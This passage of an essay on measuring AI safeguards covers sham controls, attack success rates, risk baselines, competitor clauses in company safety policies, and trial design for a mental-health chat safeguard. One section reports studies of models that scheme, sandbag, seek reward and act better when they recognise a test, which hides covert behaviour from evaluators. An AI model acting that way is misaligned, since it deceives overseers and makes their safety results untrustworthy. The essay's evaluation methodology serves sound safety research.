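| Smaller, original instructions | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14 points |
| Smaller, simpler instructions | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7 |
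| Larger, original instructions | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3 |
| Larger, simpler instructions | 82.0 | 83.9 | 2 |

The score with debate hardly changed, perhaps because the critic's ability limited it. The gain shrank because the judge became better at evaluating consultancy. A developer who read only the first row might gain 14 points by paying for a critic, or only 2 if it already had a better judge.

### Sham conditions for prompts and training

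Even an experiment that changes only one safeguard can introduce incidental differences. Health researchers control for these with placebos and other sham treatments, and AI researchers can build similar controls.

Researchers often test whether a model treats men and women differently by changing the patient's gender in a medical question and checking whether the answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did this with 919 questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of them. When they kept the gender the same and reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer in 14.1 per cent of cases. The difference between the two rates is small enough to be chance. Without the second test, the first would have looked like strong evidence of sensitivity to gender.

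Yang and colleagues liken rewording to a placebo. They recommend that it change about as much of the text as the real edit does, since larger edits should disturb a model more. An earlier study of medical decisions had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When Yang and colleagues applied such controls to that study, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

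Counting changed answers can also miss a real bias. Suppose that changing "he" to "she" alters 15 answers in 100, 13 from "refer to a specialist" to "send home" and 2 the other way. Rewording alters 14 answers, 7 in each direction. The two rates are nearly equal, but the model sends 11 more patients home when "he" becomes "she". Yang and colleagues therefore also measure the direction of the changes, and they did find a clear gender bias on a task about guessing people's occupations from their biographies. A high rate in the control condition is not reassuring either, because a model that changes one medical answer in seven after a harmless rewording is unreliable for everybody.

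The same control works when the safeguard is an instruction to the model. A developer can compare that instruction with an unrelated one of similar length.

When the safeguard is further training, the equivalent is sham training. The developer trains a second copy of the starting model for just as long, by the same method and on similar tasks, but leaves out the safety content. Suppose the original model gives 20 harmful answers per 1,000, the copy with sham training gives 14 and the copy with safety training gives 10. Further training in general accounts for six of the ten harmful answers avoided, and the safety content accounts for four.

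The original model should stay in the experiment as a third condition. Deciding whether to replace it with the safety-trained version depends on the full difference of ten, while deciding whether to keep producing safety material depends on the difference of four between the two trained copies. Including the original model also shows whether the sham training did harm. If sham training had raised the figure from 20 to 25 by weakening the model's earlier safety training, comparing only the two trained copies would make the new safety training look better than it was.

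### When the model recognises the test

A model may also work out that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. This can ruin a comparison if the intervention, or the training that comes with it, makes models more likely to recognise tests.

This happened in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to apply written rules against deception, then ran 26 tests that gave the models opportunities to lie, sabotage work or deliberately do badly.

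| Share of test cases | o3 before training | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell sharply, but the models also became more likely to write that they were being tested. Further experiments with o3 showed that this reasoning itself reduces covert actions. Apollo Research concludes that evaluation awareness may explain part of the improvement.

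A rough estimate of that part assumes that every additional case in which a model mentioned a test would otherwise have led to a covert action. Those cases would then account for 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions in o3, and 4.6 points of the 8.4-point fall in o4-mini. Most of the improvement in o3 would remain, but less than half of that in o4-mini. The true share could be smaller, since many of those cases would have been honest anyway. It could also be larger, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

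A model can also become much more aware of being tested without any safety training. The researchers compared an early and a late version of a model from a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve capabilities, and the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent. This run is not a sham condition for the anti-scheming training, because it differed in length and purpose. Even so, the rise means that a simple comparison between an older and a newer model can mislead.

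Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and in none it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2.0 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is 9.8 per cent. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, the measured rate is 7.9 per cent. Covert action appears to have fallen by about a fifth, but the model still acts covertly in 10 per cent of cases in ordinary use.

Matched sham training would help by showing how much test awareness and good behaviour ordinary training produces. But even a perfect sham won't remove the problem if the safety content itself makes a model more suspicious of tests. Dropping the cases in which a model mentions a test isn't enough either, because the remaining cases may be the most realistic ones for one model and a different selection for the other, so the two groups would no longer match. It is better to make the tests harder to tell from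 ordinary use, or to change what the model believes about being tested and compare both versions under each belief.

The order of training matters too. When the researchers gave o4-mini more capabilities training after the anti-scheming training, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still far below the original 8.7 per cent. Developers should therefore measure a safeguard's effect on the finished model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper Apollo Research announced in July 2026, found that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever a model believes its grader will reward. Such a model could do well in a safety test by predicting what the testers want, which is another reason to include sham training in these experiments.

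### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers also test safeguards by asking people or other models to get harmful answers out of a system. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. If the rate is 40 per cent for the released chatbot and 20 per cent with a new safeguard, the safeguard appears to have halved the danger.

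Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. The two rates must estimate comparable quantities, with the same kinds of request, the same definition of success and the same opportunities for the attacker. The tests must also measure those quantities accurately.

The number of attempts is easy to overlook when comparing success rates. One published comparison reported success rates of 89 per cent for one attack method and 31 per cent for another. For the first method, the researchers had collected 392 answers to each request and picked the one that looked most harmful, but for the second they had used a single answer. A request with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this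 to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

Testing both systems with the same number of attempts per request makes the comparison fair, but the number chosen can still affect which system looks safer. Suppose that with safeguard A, every harmful request has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt. With safeguard B, 80 per cent of harmful requests never succeed, and the rest have a 10 per cent chance on each attempt. With one attempt per request, an average of 2 per cent of requests succeed under either safeguard, but with ten attempts, about 18 per cent succeed at least once under A and 13 per cent under B.

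| Attempts per request (invented) | Success rate with safeguard A | Success rate with safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 20% |

The safeguards look equally good when a user gets one attempt, but safeguard B is far better when the user gets 50. The developer should test with as many attempts as a determined user could make, which depends on limits such as how soon the developer suspends accounts.

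The choice of test requests also affects the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published test. Only one clearly broke the AI company's rules, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A safeguard could score better on such a test by refusing legitimate questions.

Then someone has to decide which answers count as harmful, and this is usually another language model. If α is the true success rate, the rate that this grader reports will on average be

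(share of harmful answers it catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful answers 50 per cent of the time. A grader is 80 per cent accurate on both, but the rates measured with it are 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. This would happen if the grader flagged 76 per cent of the first system's harmful answers and 16 per cent of its harmless ones, but 90 per cent of the second system's harmful answers and 30 per cent of its harmless ones.

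A grader's errors can also distort the comparison when its error rates are the same for both versions, particularly if harmful answers are rare. Suppose a safeguard cuts the true rate of harmful answers from 2 to 1 per cent. For both versions, the grader catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The reported rate then falls only from 6.7 to 5.85 per cent, so the safeguard appears to reduce harmful answers by about an eighth when it actually halves them.

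Safeguards often change how a model writes, so the grader's error rates are likely to differ between versions. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which graders frequently mistook one model's distinctive safe replies for harmful ones. A developer can check for this by having experts regrade a random sample of both harmful and harmless answers from each version, without knowing which version produced them. The developer can then use the grader's error rates for each version to solve the formula for α.

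### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Testers sometimes switch off a system's filters or use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. These tests can show what the model is able to do, and what might happen if somebody stole it or bypassed its protections. But Chouldechova and colleagues treat a system's settings as part of what a test measures, and by the same reasoning a model without its safeguards is a different system from the product people use.

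Such a test can rank two products in the wrong order. Suppose one company's model can complete 60 of 100 harmful tasks with its safeguards off, and another's can complete 80. With the safeguards on, the first product completes 12 and the second 4. The second product is safer for ordinary users, but its more capable model would make it more dangerous if both sets of safeguards failed.

Testing a new safeguard on an unprotected model has the same weakness. In the factorial example, this test would overstate the filter's benefit to users eightfold.

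## Keeping the baseline fixed when models and competitors change

A developer that has tested a filter on the right version of its product has to choose a baseline again at the next release. The obvious choices are the version now on sale, which may be more dangerous than the one before it, and a rival's model with fewer safeguards. Total risk can keep growing even if each of these comparisons is accurate.

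Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, and absolute risk is the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI companies' use of marginal risk with the practice in most mature safety-critical industries, where engineers estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and compare it with a criterion set in advance. AI companies have a practical reason to use marginal risk. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely an AI model is to cause one, so it is easier to measure how much a model adds to what people could already do.

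### Baselines with and without existing AI

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

Suppose an uplift study finds that 20 of every 100 novices can complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2023, 39 with the best model now available, and 43 with a model about to be released. The new model's marginal risk is 23 percentage points against the pre-AI baseline (the 2023 tools) and 4 points against the post-AI baseline (the best available model). The developer can use the 4-point difference to estimate what its release will change if the other models stay available. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs the 23-point difference,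 because it measures how much more dangerous novices have become since 2023.

The post-AI figure depends on those other models staying available. Nobody can recall an open-weights model once people have downloaded it, but a company can repair or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. If the 39 comes from a company-run model, and the company repairs it next month, leaving the best remaining model at only 24, the new release will add 19 points instead of 4.

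Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in stating which baseline they used. A company could therefore report "a small increase in risk" and leave readers unsure whether it meant an increase since 2023 or since last month.

### How small increases add up

The jump from 20 to 43 could have come from eight modest releases, each of which raised the novices' success rate by a tenth.

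| Release (invented) | Successes per 100 novices | Change from previous release | Change from 2023 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 tools | 20.0 | | |
| 1 | 22.0 | +10% | +10% |
| 2 | 24.2 | +10% | +21% |
| 4 | 29.3 | +10% | +46% |
| 8 | 42.9 | +10% | +114% |

After eight releases the risk is 2.1 times the original (1.1⁸), even though each release was accurately reported as a 10 per cent increase. The eighth release also added almost twice as many successes as the first, 3.9 per 100 instead of 2. This is one reason to state increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends. It gives the example that a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

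Many of these reports would not have mentioned an increase. A study needs about 6,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the step from 20 to 22, and uplift studies rarely have more than a few hundred. A developer could therefore run a study at every release and find no significant difference each time. Detecting the whole rise from 20 to 42.9 takes only about 66 people per group, so the comparison with 2023 is more informative and much cheaper to run.

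A limit on the increase per release does little to prevent risk from building up, because a company can make smaller increases more often. If each release may add 10 per cent, a company that releases one model a year can raise the risk by 10 per cent a year, while a company that releases one a month can triple it in that time. Increases also compound across companies. If five companies each release one model in turn, and each model adds 10 per cent to the risk of the best one available, the risk rises by 61 per cent.

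The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI companies, discusses this problem as "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The paper also gives two objections to a baseline frozen in 2023: it could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The argument for comparing with rivals

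A competitor baseline goes further than a post-AI baseline because it lets a rival's conduct determine how much protection a company provides. Under the marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

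Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic said it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 900 of them. If all 900 then get the same help from a rival's model, the safeguards have made no one safer, though the company has paid for them and annoyed some legitimate users.

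Anthropic made a broader argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, so on this view one company's restraint may do harm. That could be right, but it depends on a forecast of who would lead and how they would behave, which a test comparing two models cannot provide.

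Other companies' policies account for competitors' models in different ways. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework allows weaker security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Meta's February 2025 framework places a model in its "critical" category only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. On Williams and colleagues' reading, the Code appears to let companies consider open models when deciding how well to protect a model from theft, which makes sense if a thief could download an equivalent for free. They find it less clear whether companies may also do so for safeguards against harmful behaviour.

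These policies change often, so anyone who relies on one should record its version and date, as with a model. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", but the October 2024 version removed that condition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but removed that sentence seven months later. OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework in May for European and Californian law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

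Readers can also mistake a conditional promise for a firm one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, points out that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that many people still read the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

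### Why matching a rival can raise the total risk

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI doubt that companies can tell when a competitor clause applies. A company has to judge whether the rival's model is dangerous enough, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and whether lowering its own would leave total risk about the same. If it gets each judgement right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only about half the time.

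It is hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stricter protections, even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections while still working out whether the model had crossed that threshold. A company knows much less about a rival's model, and rivals may keep some of their safeguards secret.

Having many rivals makes a mistake more likely. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that any given rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. With seven rivals, it has a 52 per cent chance of making this mistake about at least one of them, and one mistake is enough to trigger the clause.

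The claim that the total risk would stay the same also fails for several kinds of harm. In the misuse example, it holds only if all 900 people stopped by the safeguards find the rival's model and switch to it. Williams and colleagues consider this questionable, because some may not know that the rival's model can help them, or may find it harder to use. If 630 switch and 270 give up, removing the safeguards gives 270 more people the help they wanted. People who would have used the rival's model anyway may also gain, since two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

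For accidents, such as a chatbot worsening a user's delusions, how many people use each chatbot matters more than whether a worse one exists, because the worse one does not harm people who don't use it. Suppose a company has 100 million users and its chatbot seriously harms 10 per million each year, while a rival has 20 million users and harms 30 per million. Together they harm 1,600 people a year. If the larger company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, it will harm 3,000 of its own users a year and the total will rise to 3,600.

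Standards can also fall in steps. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival keeps it from becoming the least careful company, but it sets no minimum. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90 per cent of misuse and a new rival's stop 60 per cent. The company could go down to 65 per cent. If another newcomer then stops only 30 per cent, the company could go down to 35 per cent, and so could every other company with the same clause. The requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase protects better, provided that the company measures the increase from the risk level before its first reduction, not the level after its most recent one.

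Williams and colleagues show what such clauses would permit, but they give no example of a company that has lowered its safeguards under one. They leave open how often companies will use the clauses.

### When one more developer seems to make no difference

Marginal risk can be small either because total risk is low or because it is already very high. For example, if several developers each have an independent chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once, each developer adds little to the total risk when the others are already very likely to cause it.

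| Chance for each developer (invented) | Total with three developers | Total with four developers | Added by the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 3.94% | 0.97 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 93.75% | 6.25 points |

If each of four developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the fourth adds about a quarter of the total risk. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the fourth adds only about a fifteenth of the total, because the other three would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. The outcome is then overdetermined, meaning more than one cause would be enough to produce it.

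The developers' risks are also unlikely to be independent, since they use similar technology. Suppose the danger comes entirely from one flaw that either affects all their models or none of them, with even odds. The total is then 50 per cent whether there is one developer or four, and the fourth adds nothing. It can correctly report a marginal risk of zero. Each of the others can say the same, yet if all four stopped together they would remove the whole 50 per cent. (A fourth developer may also make the others hurry, which would raise the total in a way that this arithmetic leaves out.)

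Meta's definition of a critical model has this difficulty. If two companies release equally dangerous models, removing one would not prevent a catastrophe that the other could also enable, so neither model is critical under a literal reading of the definition. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition, and Meta may handle such cases sensibly in practice.

Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness they all helped to cause.

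Marginal risk is useful to a single developer deciding what to do when its competitors will carry on regardless, but a regulator who can restrain all developers at once needs to know the total risk.

### "At least as good" in transport and medicine

European transport regulation has a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway that replaces its signalling must show that the new signals are at least as safe overall as the old ones, although it may accept a little more risk of one kind in return for less of another.

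GAMAB also compares a new product with existing ones, but its reference is a good existing system, so the standard tightens as systems improve, whereas a competitor clause uses the least careful rival, so the standard loosens when a worse one appears. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

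GAMAB is easier to apply to railways because engineers have decades of accident records for the old system, and a new signalling system usually does the same job. A chatbot that is newly able to plan a cyberattack may have no equivalent predecessor. The rule also doesn't cap total harm, since twice as many equally safe trains will have about twice as many accidents.

In medicine, a new drug can pass a non-inferiority trial even if it is slightly worse than an existing one. Researchers use these trials when the new drug has some other advantage, such as a lower price, and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They decide in advance how much worse the new drug can be, a limit called the margin, and the drug passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference shows it to be no worse than that.

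Suppose the existing drug cures 70 of 100 patients, a placebo cures 50, and the margin is 5 points. With 1,800 patients in each group, a new drug that also cures 70 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing. The chance falls to about 50 per cent for a drug that cures 68 and about 10 per cent for one that cures 66.

The danger comes from repetition. If the drug that cures 68 passes and becomes the comparison for the next trial, a drug that cures 66 has about an even chance of passing. After ten such steps, doctors would be prescribing something no better than a placebo, even though every drug had passed a sound trial against the one before. Statisticians call this biocreep. Ten passes in a row would happen only about once in a thousand times if each step had a single candidate, but they become much more likely if companies test several candidates at each step and sell whichever passes.

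Researchers can prevent most of the drift by always testing against the best established drug instead of the most recent one. They can also set the margin as a fraction of that drug's advantage over a placebo. Here the 5-point margin is a quarter of the 20-point advantage, so a new drug that passes should keep at least three-quarters of the benefit. But the 20-point figure comes from older trials. If bacteria have since become resistant and the established drug now cures only 52 patients in 100, a new drug that cures 50 could pass even if it works no better than a placebo.

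Carelessness is also more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial than in an ordinary one. If many patients in both groups forget to take their pills, the two drugs will look more alike, which makes a poor drug look acceptable. In an ordinary trial, the same problem would make a good drug look useless.

Suppose a developer wants a cheaper replacement for a filter that stops 60 of every 100 harmful answers, and accepts any candidate that stops at most 5 fewer than the current filter. After six replacements, the filter could stop only 30. If the developer compared every candidate with the original filter instead, it would reject any that stopped fewer than 55. It would also have to test every candidate against current attacks, because attackers may have since learned to bypass the original, in which case matching it wouldn't show that a candidate still works.

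### A safety case built on "no worse"

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Some safety cases for AI compare the AI with whatever it will replace, because nobody knows the right answers. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) note that the correct outcome may be unknowable or take too long to appear, especially for long-standing processes that people regard as safe by convention.

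*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from government purchasing. Two officials usually score each bid independently and settle disagreements through discussion or with the help of a third person. In a pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two officials. The developers gave the model the bid and the scoring rules but did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

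On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0 per cent for the two-person process and 2.8 per cent for the process with one person and the AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse and that the government can safely adopt it. They recommend continued monitoring after adoption.

The figures support a narrower conclusion, because inconsistency measures how much the reviewers disagree, not how often they are wrong. Two reviewers who make the same mistake count as perfectly consistent.

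| Per 1,000 bids (invented) | Two people | One person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree | 30 | 28 |
| Both make the same mistake | 20 | 60 |
| Both are right | 950 | 912 |

The AI process in this table is slightly better by the safety case's measure, but it produces three times as many shared mistakes, and nobody will review them because the reviewers agreed. This could happen if both the official and the model overrate well-written but weak bids. If the government later replaced the second official with another copy of the same model, inconsistency might fall almost to zero, which would look like a further improvement even though the government would in effect have only one reviewer.

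The margin is also generous. Lee and colleagues set the limit at 5 per cent but apply it in two ways. In one place they report the difference as −0.2 points, which is the gap between the two processes. In another they report it as 2.8 per cent, which is the new process's own inconsistency rate. If the limit applies to the gap, the new process could have reached 8 per cent inconsistency, well over twice the old rate, and still have been "no worse". If it applies to the rate, the test doesn't compare the new process with the old one.

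Chance also makes the estimated difference uncertain. If we treat the two rates as simple proportions of 200 separate bids, the interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 points, so the data are compatible with inconsistency doubling. The true interval may be narrower because both pairs scored the same bids. The synthetic bids also don't include any written to appeal to the model, which real suppliers will have every reason to try.

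Lee and colleagues give no separate argument that the two-person process is a suitable standard, because the government's purchasing rules already accept it. This acceptance suggests that officials will tolerate the process's errors, but it doesn't show how many it makes. If two officials wrongly reject one good bid in ten, another process could do the same and still count as no worse.

The synthetic bids offered a way to avoid much of this problem. Researchers who write a bid can plant a fault in it, such as an expired licence or a price that doesn't add up, and count how often each pair of reviewers misses it. For part of the job, this would let them measure accuracy instead of agreement, though it would not show which of two sound bids offers better value.

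The same paper's examples of safety reasoning show how such comparisons could form a chain. In one, a new version of a model counts as safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions used safely for over a year. In another, a new model counts as safe because it does as well as widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Lee and colleagues warn that such reasoning can't guarantee future behaviour. If each new model in turn becomes one of the widely used models, the evidence that the first was safe gets older with each comparison.

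### Fixing the baseline, setting a limit and reporting both comparisons

The simplest protection is a dated baseline. A developer specifies the tools or model version for comparison and uses them at every release, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic did something like this under its earlier policy, using a fixed 2023 baseline to judge a model's risk before safeguards.

Old results aren't enough for a before-and-after comparison, so the developer should keep copies of the old model and tools and run them again alongside the new ones. Some baselines will eventually become impossible to run, for example because a company shuts down an old model or because few volunteers remember how to work without AI. Before that happens, the developer can run the old and new baselines side by side and record the gap between them, as statisticians do when they link an old price index to a new one. Each link adds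 error, so it is better to replace the baseline rarely.

The Frontier Model Forum's objection that threats also change without AI is fair, but testing a further group of novices now, without AI, can measure that change. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment has raised the novices' success rate without AI from 20 to 23 per 100 since 2023. Of the total rise from 20 to 42.9, 3 points are then due to the equipment and 19.9 to AI.

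A fixed baseline shows how far the risk has risen, but a developer also needs an absolute limit to know when to stop. If the limit in the novice example were 40 successes per 100, the seventh release would pass at 39 and the eighth would fail, even though its 10 per cent increase was no larger than the earlier ones. A developer that tracked the total would see at the fourth release that it had room for only three more at that pace, and would have time to build better safeguards. Alaga and Chen similarly recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

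Companies have been reluctant to set such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The scores involve judgement and cover what companies wrote, not what they do, and some of the policies have since changed. Still, Stelling and colleagues make a good case that an explicit limit would let outsiders see when a company had weakened its standards.

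A company could already set a limit on harms that can be counted, such as crash diets. Any number for catastrophes will be partly guesswork, so companies tend to use thresholds for dangerous capabilities instead. A threshold can serve the same purpose if the company defines it in advance and does not raise it when a rival crosses it. Even if five developers each keep to a limit of 1 per cent risk of the same catastrophe, the total risk could be almost 5 per cent, so somebody with authority over all of them has to decide how to divide a lower total among them.

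Developers should also report comparisons with the fixed baseline and the current default side by side. Suppose the developer of the eighth model adds a safeguard that reduces the novices' success rate from 42.9 to 30 per 100.

| Model with the safeguard, compared with | Successes per 100 in the comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the safeguard | 42.9 | −12.9 |
| The best model already available | 39.0 | −9.0 |
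| The tools of 2023 | 20.0 | +10.0 |
| The absolute limit | 40.0 | −10.0 |

The safeguard is clearly worth having, and with it the new model is less dangerous than the best one already available. But novices are still 50% more likely to succeed than they were in 2023, and a report with only the first two rows would not have shown this.

A company that reports against a fixed baseline can still take its competitors into account. It may release a model because a rival's is worse, or drop a safeguard that no longer prevents anything. But it would have to publish how much the total had risen when it did so, and regulators could see when many such decisions, each defensible on its own, had taken the industry past the limit.

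## A worked evaluation of a safeguard in a deployed chat assistant

Suppose a company runs a general chat assistant that some people turn to in distress. When a classifier detects distress, the assistant already replies sympathetically and gives a crisis line number. The company wants to add a safeguard in which the assistant asks how much danger the user is in and what might keep them from seeking help, then offers to practise a call to the crisis line or help them write to a friend.

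Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recommend features like these in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*. They argue that a chatbot that only recites a crisis-line number may put people off, such as a teenager talking about distress for the first time. Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and several of them have worked for Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot. But if a well-meant referral can backfire, the new safeguard can too, so the trial has to be able to detect harm as well as benefit.

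### The four groups

| Group | What users have for 90 days |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | No assistant, but a page of crisis lines and local services, and any other help they find |
| Default | The assistant as it is now, including the crisis-line number |
| Sham notice | The default, plus a short exchange about privacy settings |
| Safeguard | The default, plus the new exchange about getting help |

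The sham notice appears at the same moments as the safeguard and takes about as long. The company still needs the plain default group, in case the sham notice's questions about privacy upset people in the middle of a painful conversation.

The default needs a precise description because chatbots differ so much. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts. General-purpose models gave a crisis referral in 82.9 per cent of cases and companion apps in 5.4 per cent. A safeguard that only added a referral could therefore change at most 17 conversations in 100 with a general-purpose model, but almost 95 in 100 with a companion app.

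Giving the first group a list of resources is easier to justify than giving it nothing, and closer to what people would have without the assistant. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève et al., 2026) describes a plan for a similar comparison, between offering professional help through social media and providing resources. As in a health trial, the company also needs to be uncertain about which group will do best (equipoise).

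### Participants, outcome and assignment

The company invites adults whose conversations the classifier flagged in the past week. Staff refer anyone in immediate danger to emergency help instead of enrolling them. Participants must agree to be assigned to any of the four groups, including the one that gives up the assistant for 90 days. The users most attached to the assistant will probably refuse, but the company can run a separate trial for them with the other three groups.

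Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that researchers can run a group without AI. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users who were willing to stop using AI assistants for $40 a week, and used the study's software to block more than thirty assistants. They randomly assigned people to stop for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day. The one-day stop was meant to keep dropout rates similar in the two groups.

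The main outcome in the company's trial is serious self-harm within 90 days, measured using hospital records and a confidential interview. Unlike a crisis referral or a badly judged reply, self-harm can also occur among people without the assistant. Counting referrals also wouldn't show whether a referral put a user off, and experts often disagree when they rate replies. OpenAI reported that clinicians grading its replies agreed in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases.

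Hospital visits alone would also be a poor measure. If the safeguard encourages people to seek help, visits could rise while users become safer. The company therefore records doctor visits and crisis line calls separately, and asks every group the same interview questions.

The company randomises users rather than conversations. If it randomised conversations, one person could get the safeguard on Monday and the default on Tuesday, and nobody could tell which had caused an injury in the second month.

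The company also has to flag users before assigning them, because the group without the assistant would have no conversations to scan. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, could assign first because they ran their trial on Koko, an app where users help each other with their problems. They assigned 39,450 people at sign-up and studied the 1,580 whose posts were later classified as a crisis. That was fair because both versions of the app were the same until the classifier flagged someone.

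Some users will say the classifier was wrong about them. On Koko, about a third of flagged users denied being in a crisis, and half of those said they had posted about somebody else. Jaroszewski and colleagues sensibly kept them all in the analysis, because 41 per cent of the users who said they had been misclassified and answered the follow-up questions reported using crisis services.

### When users affect one another

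The comparison between groups assumes that one user's assignment does not affect another user's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and it can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is.

Suppose the rate of serious self-harm is 60 per 1,000 users with the default and 50 with the safeguard. If one default user in ten hears about the safeguard's advice from a friend and benefits as much, the default group's rate falls to 59. The measured reduction is then 9 per 1,000 instead of 10. This kind of interference was clearly possible on Koko, because its users wrote advice for each other. Someone the intervention had helped might have written better replies to people in the control group.

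Crowded crisis lines could cause the opposite error. Suppose a quarter of all distressed users in the country have the safeguard during the trial, and their extra calls lengthen everyone's wait. If this raises the rate by 1 per 1,000 in every group, the groups still differ by 10. But a launch to all users would bring four times as many extra calls. If the harm from waiting also quadrupled, the rate would fall from 60 to 54, a drop of 6 rather than 10.

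The company could assign whole regions, each served by its own crisis line, instead of individual users. As when a school district assigns whole schools, the company then needs more people. The sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of users in each region and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between regions. With 100 users per region and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so the trial has to be twice as large.

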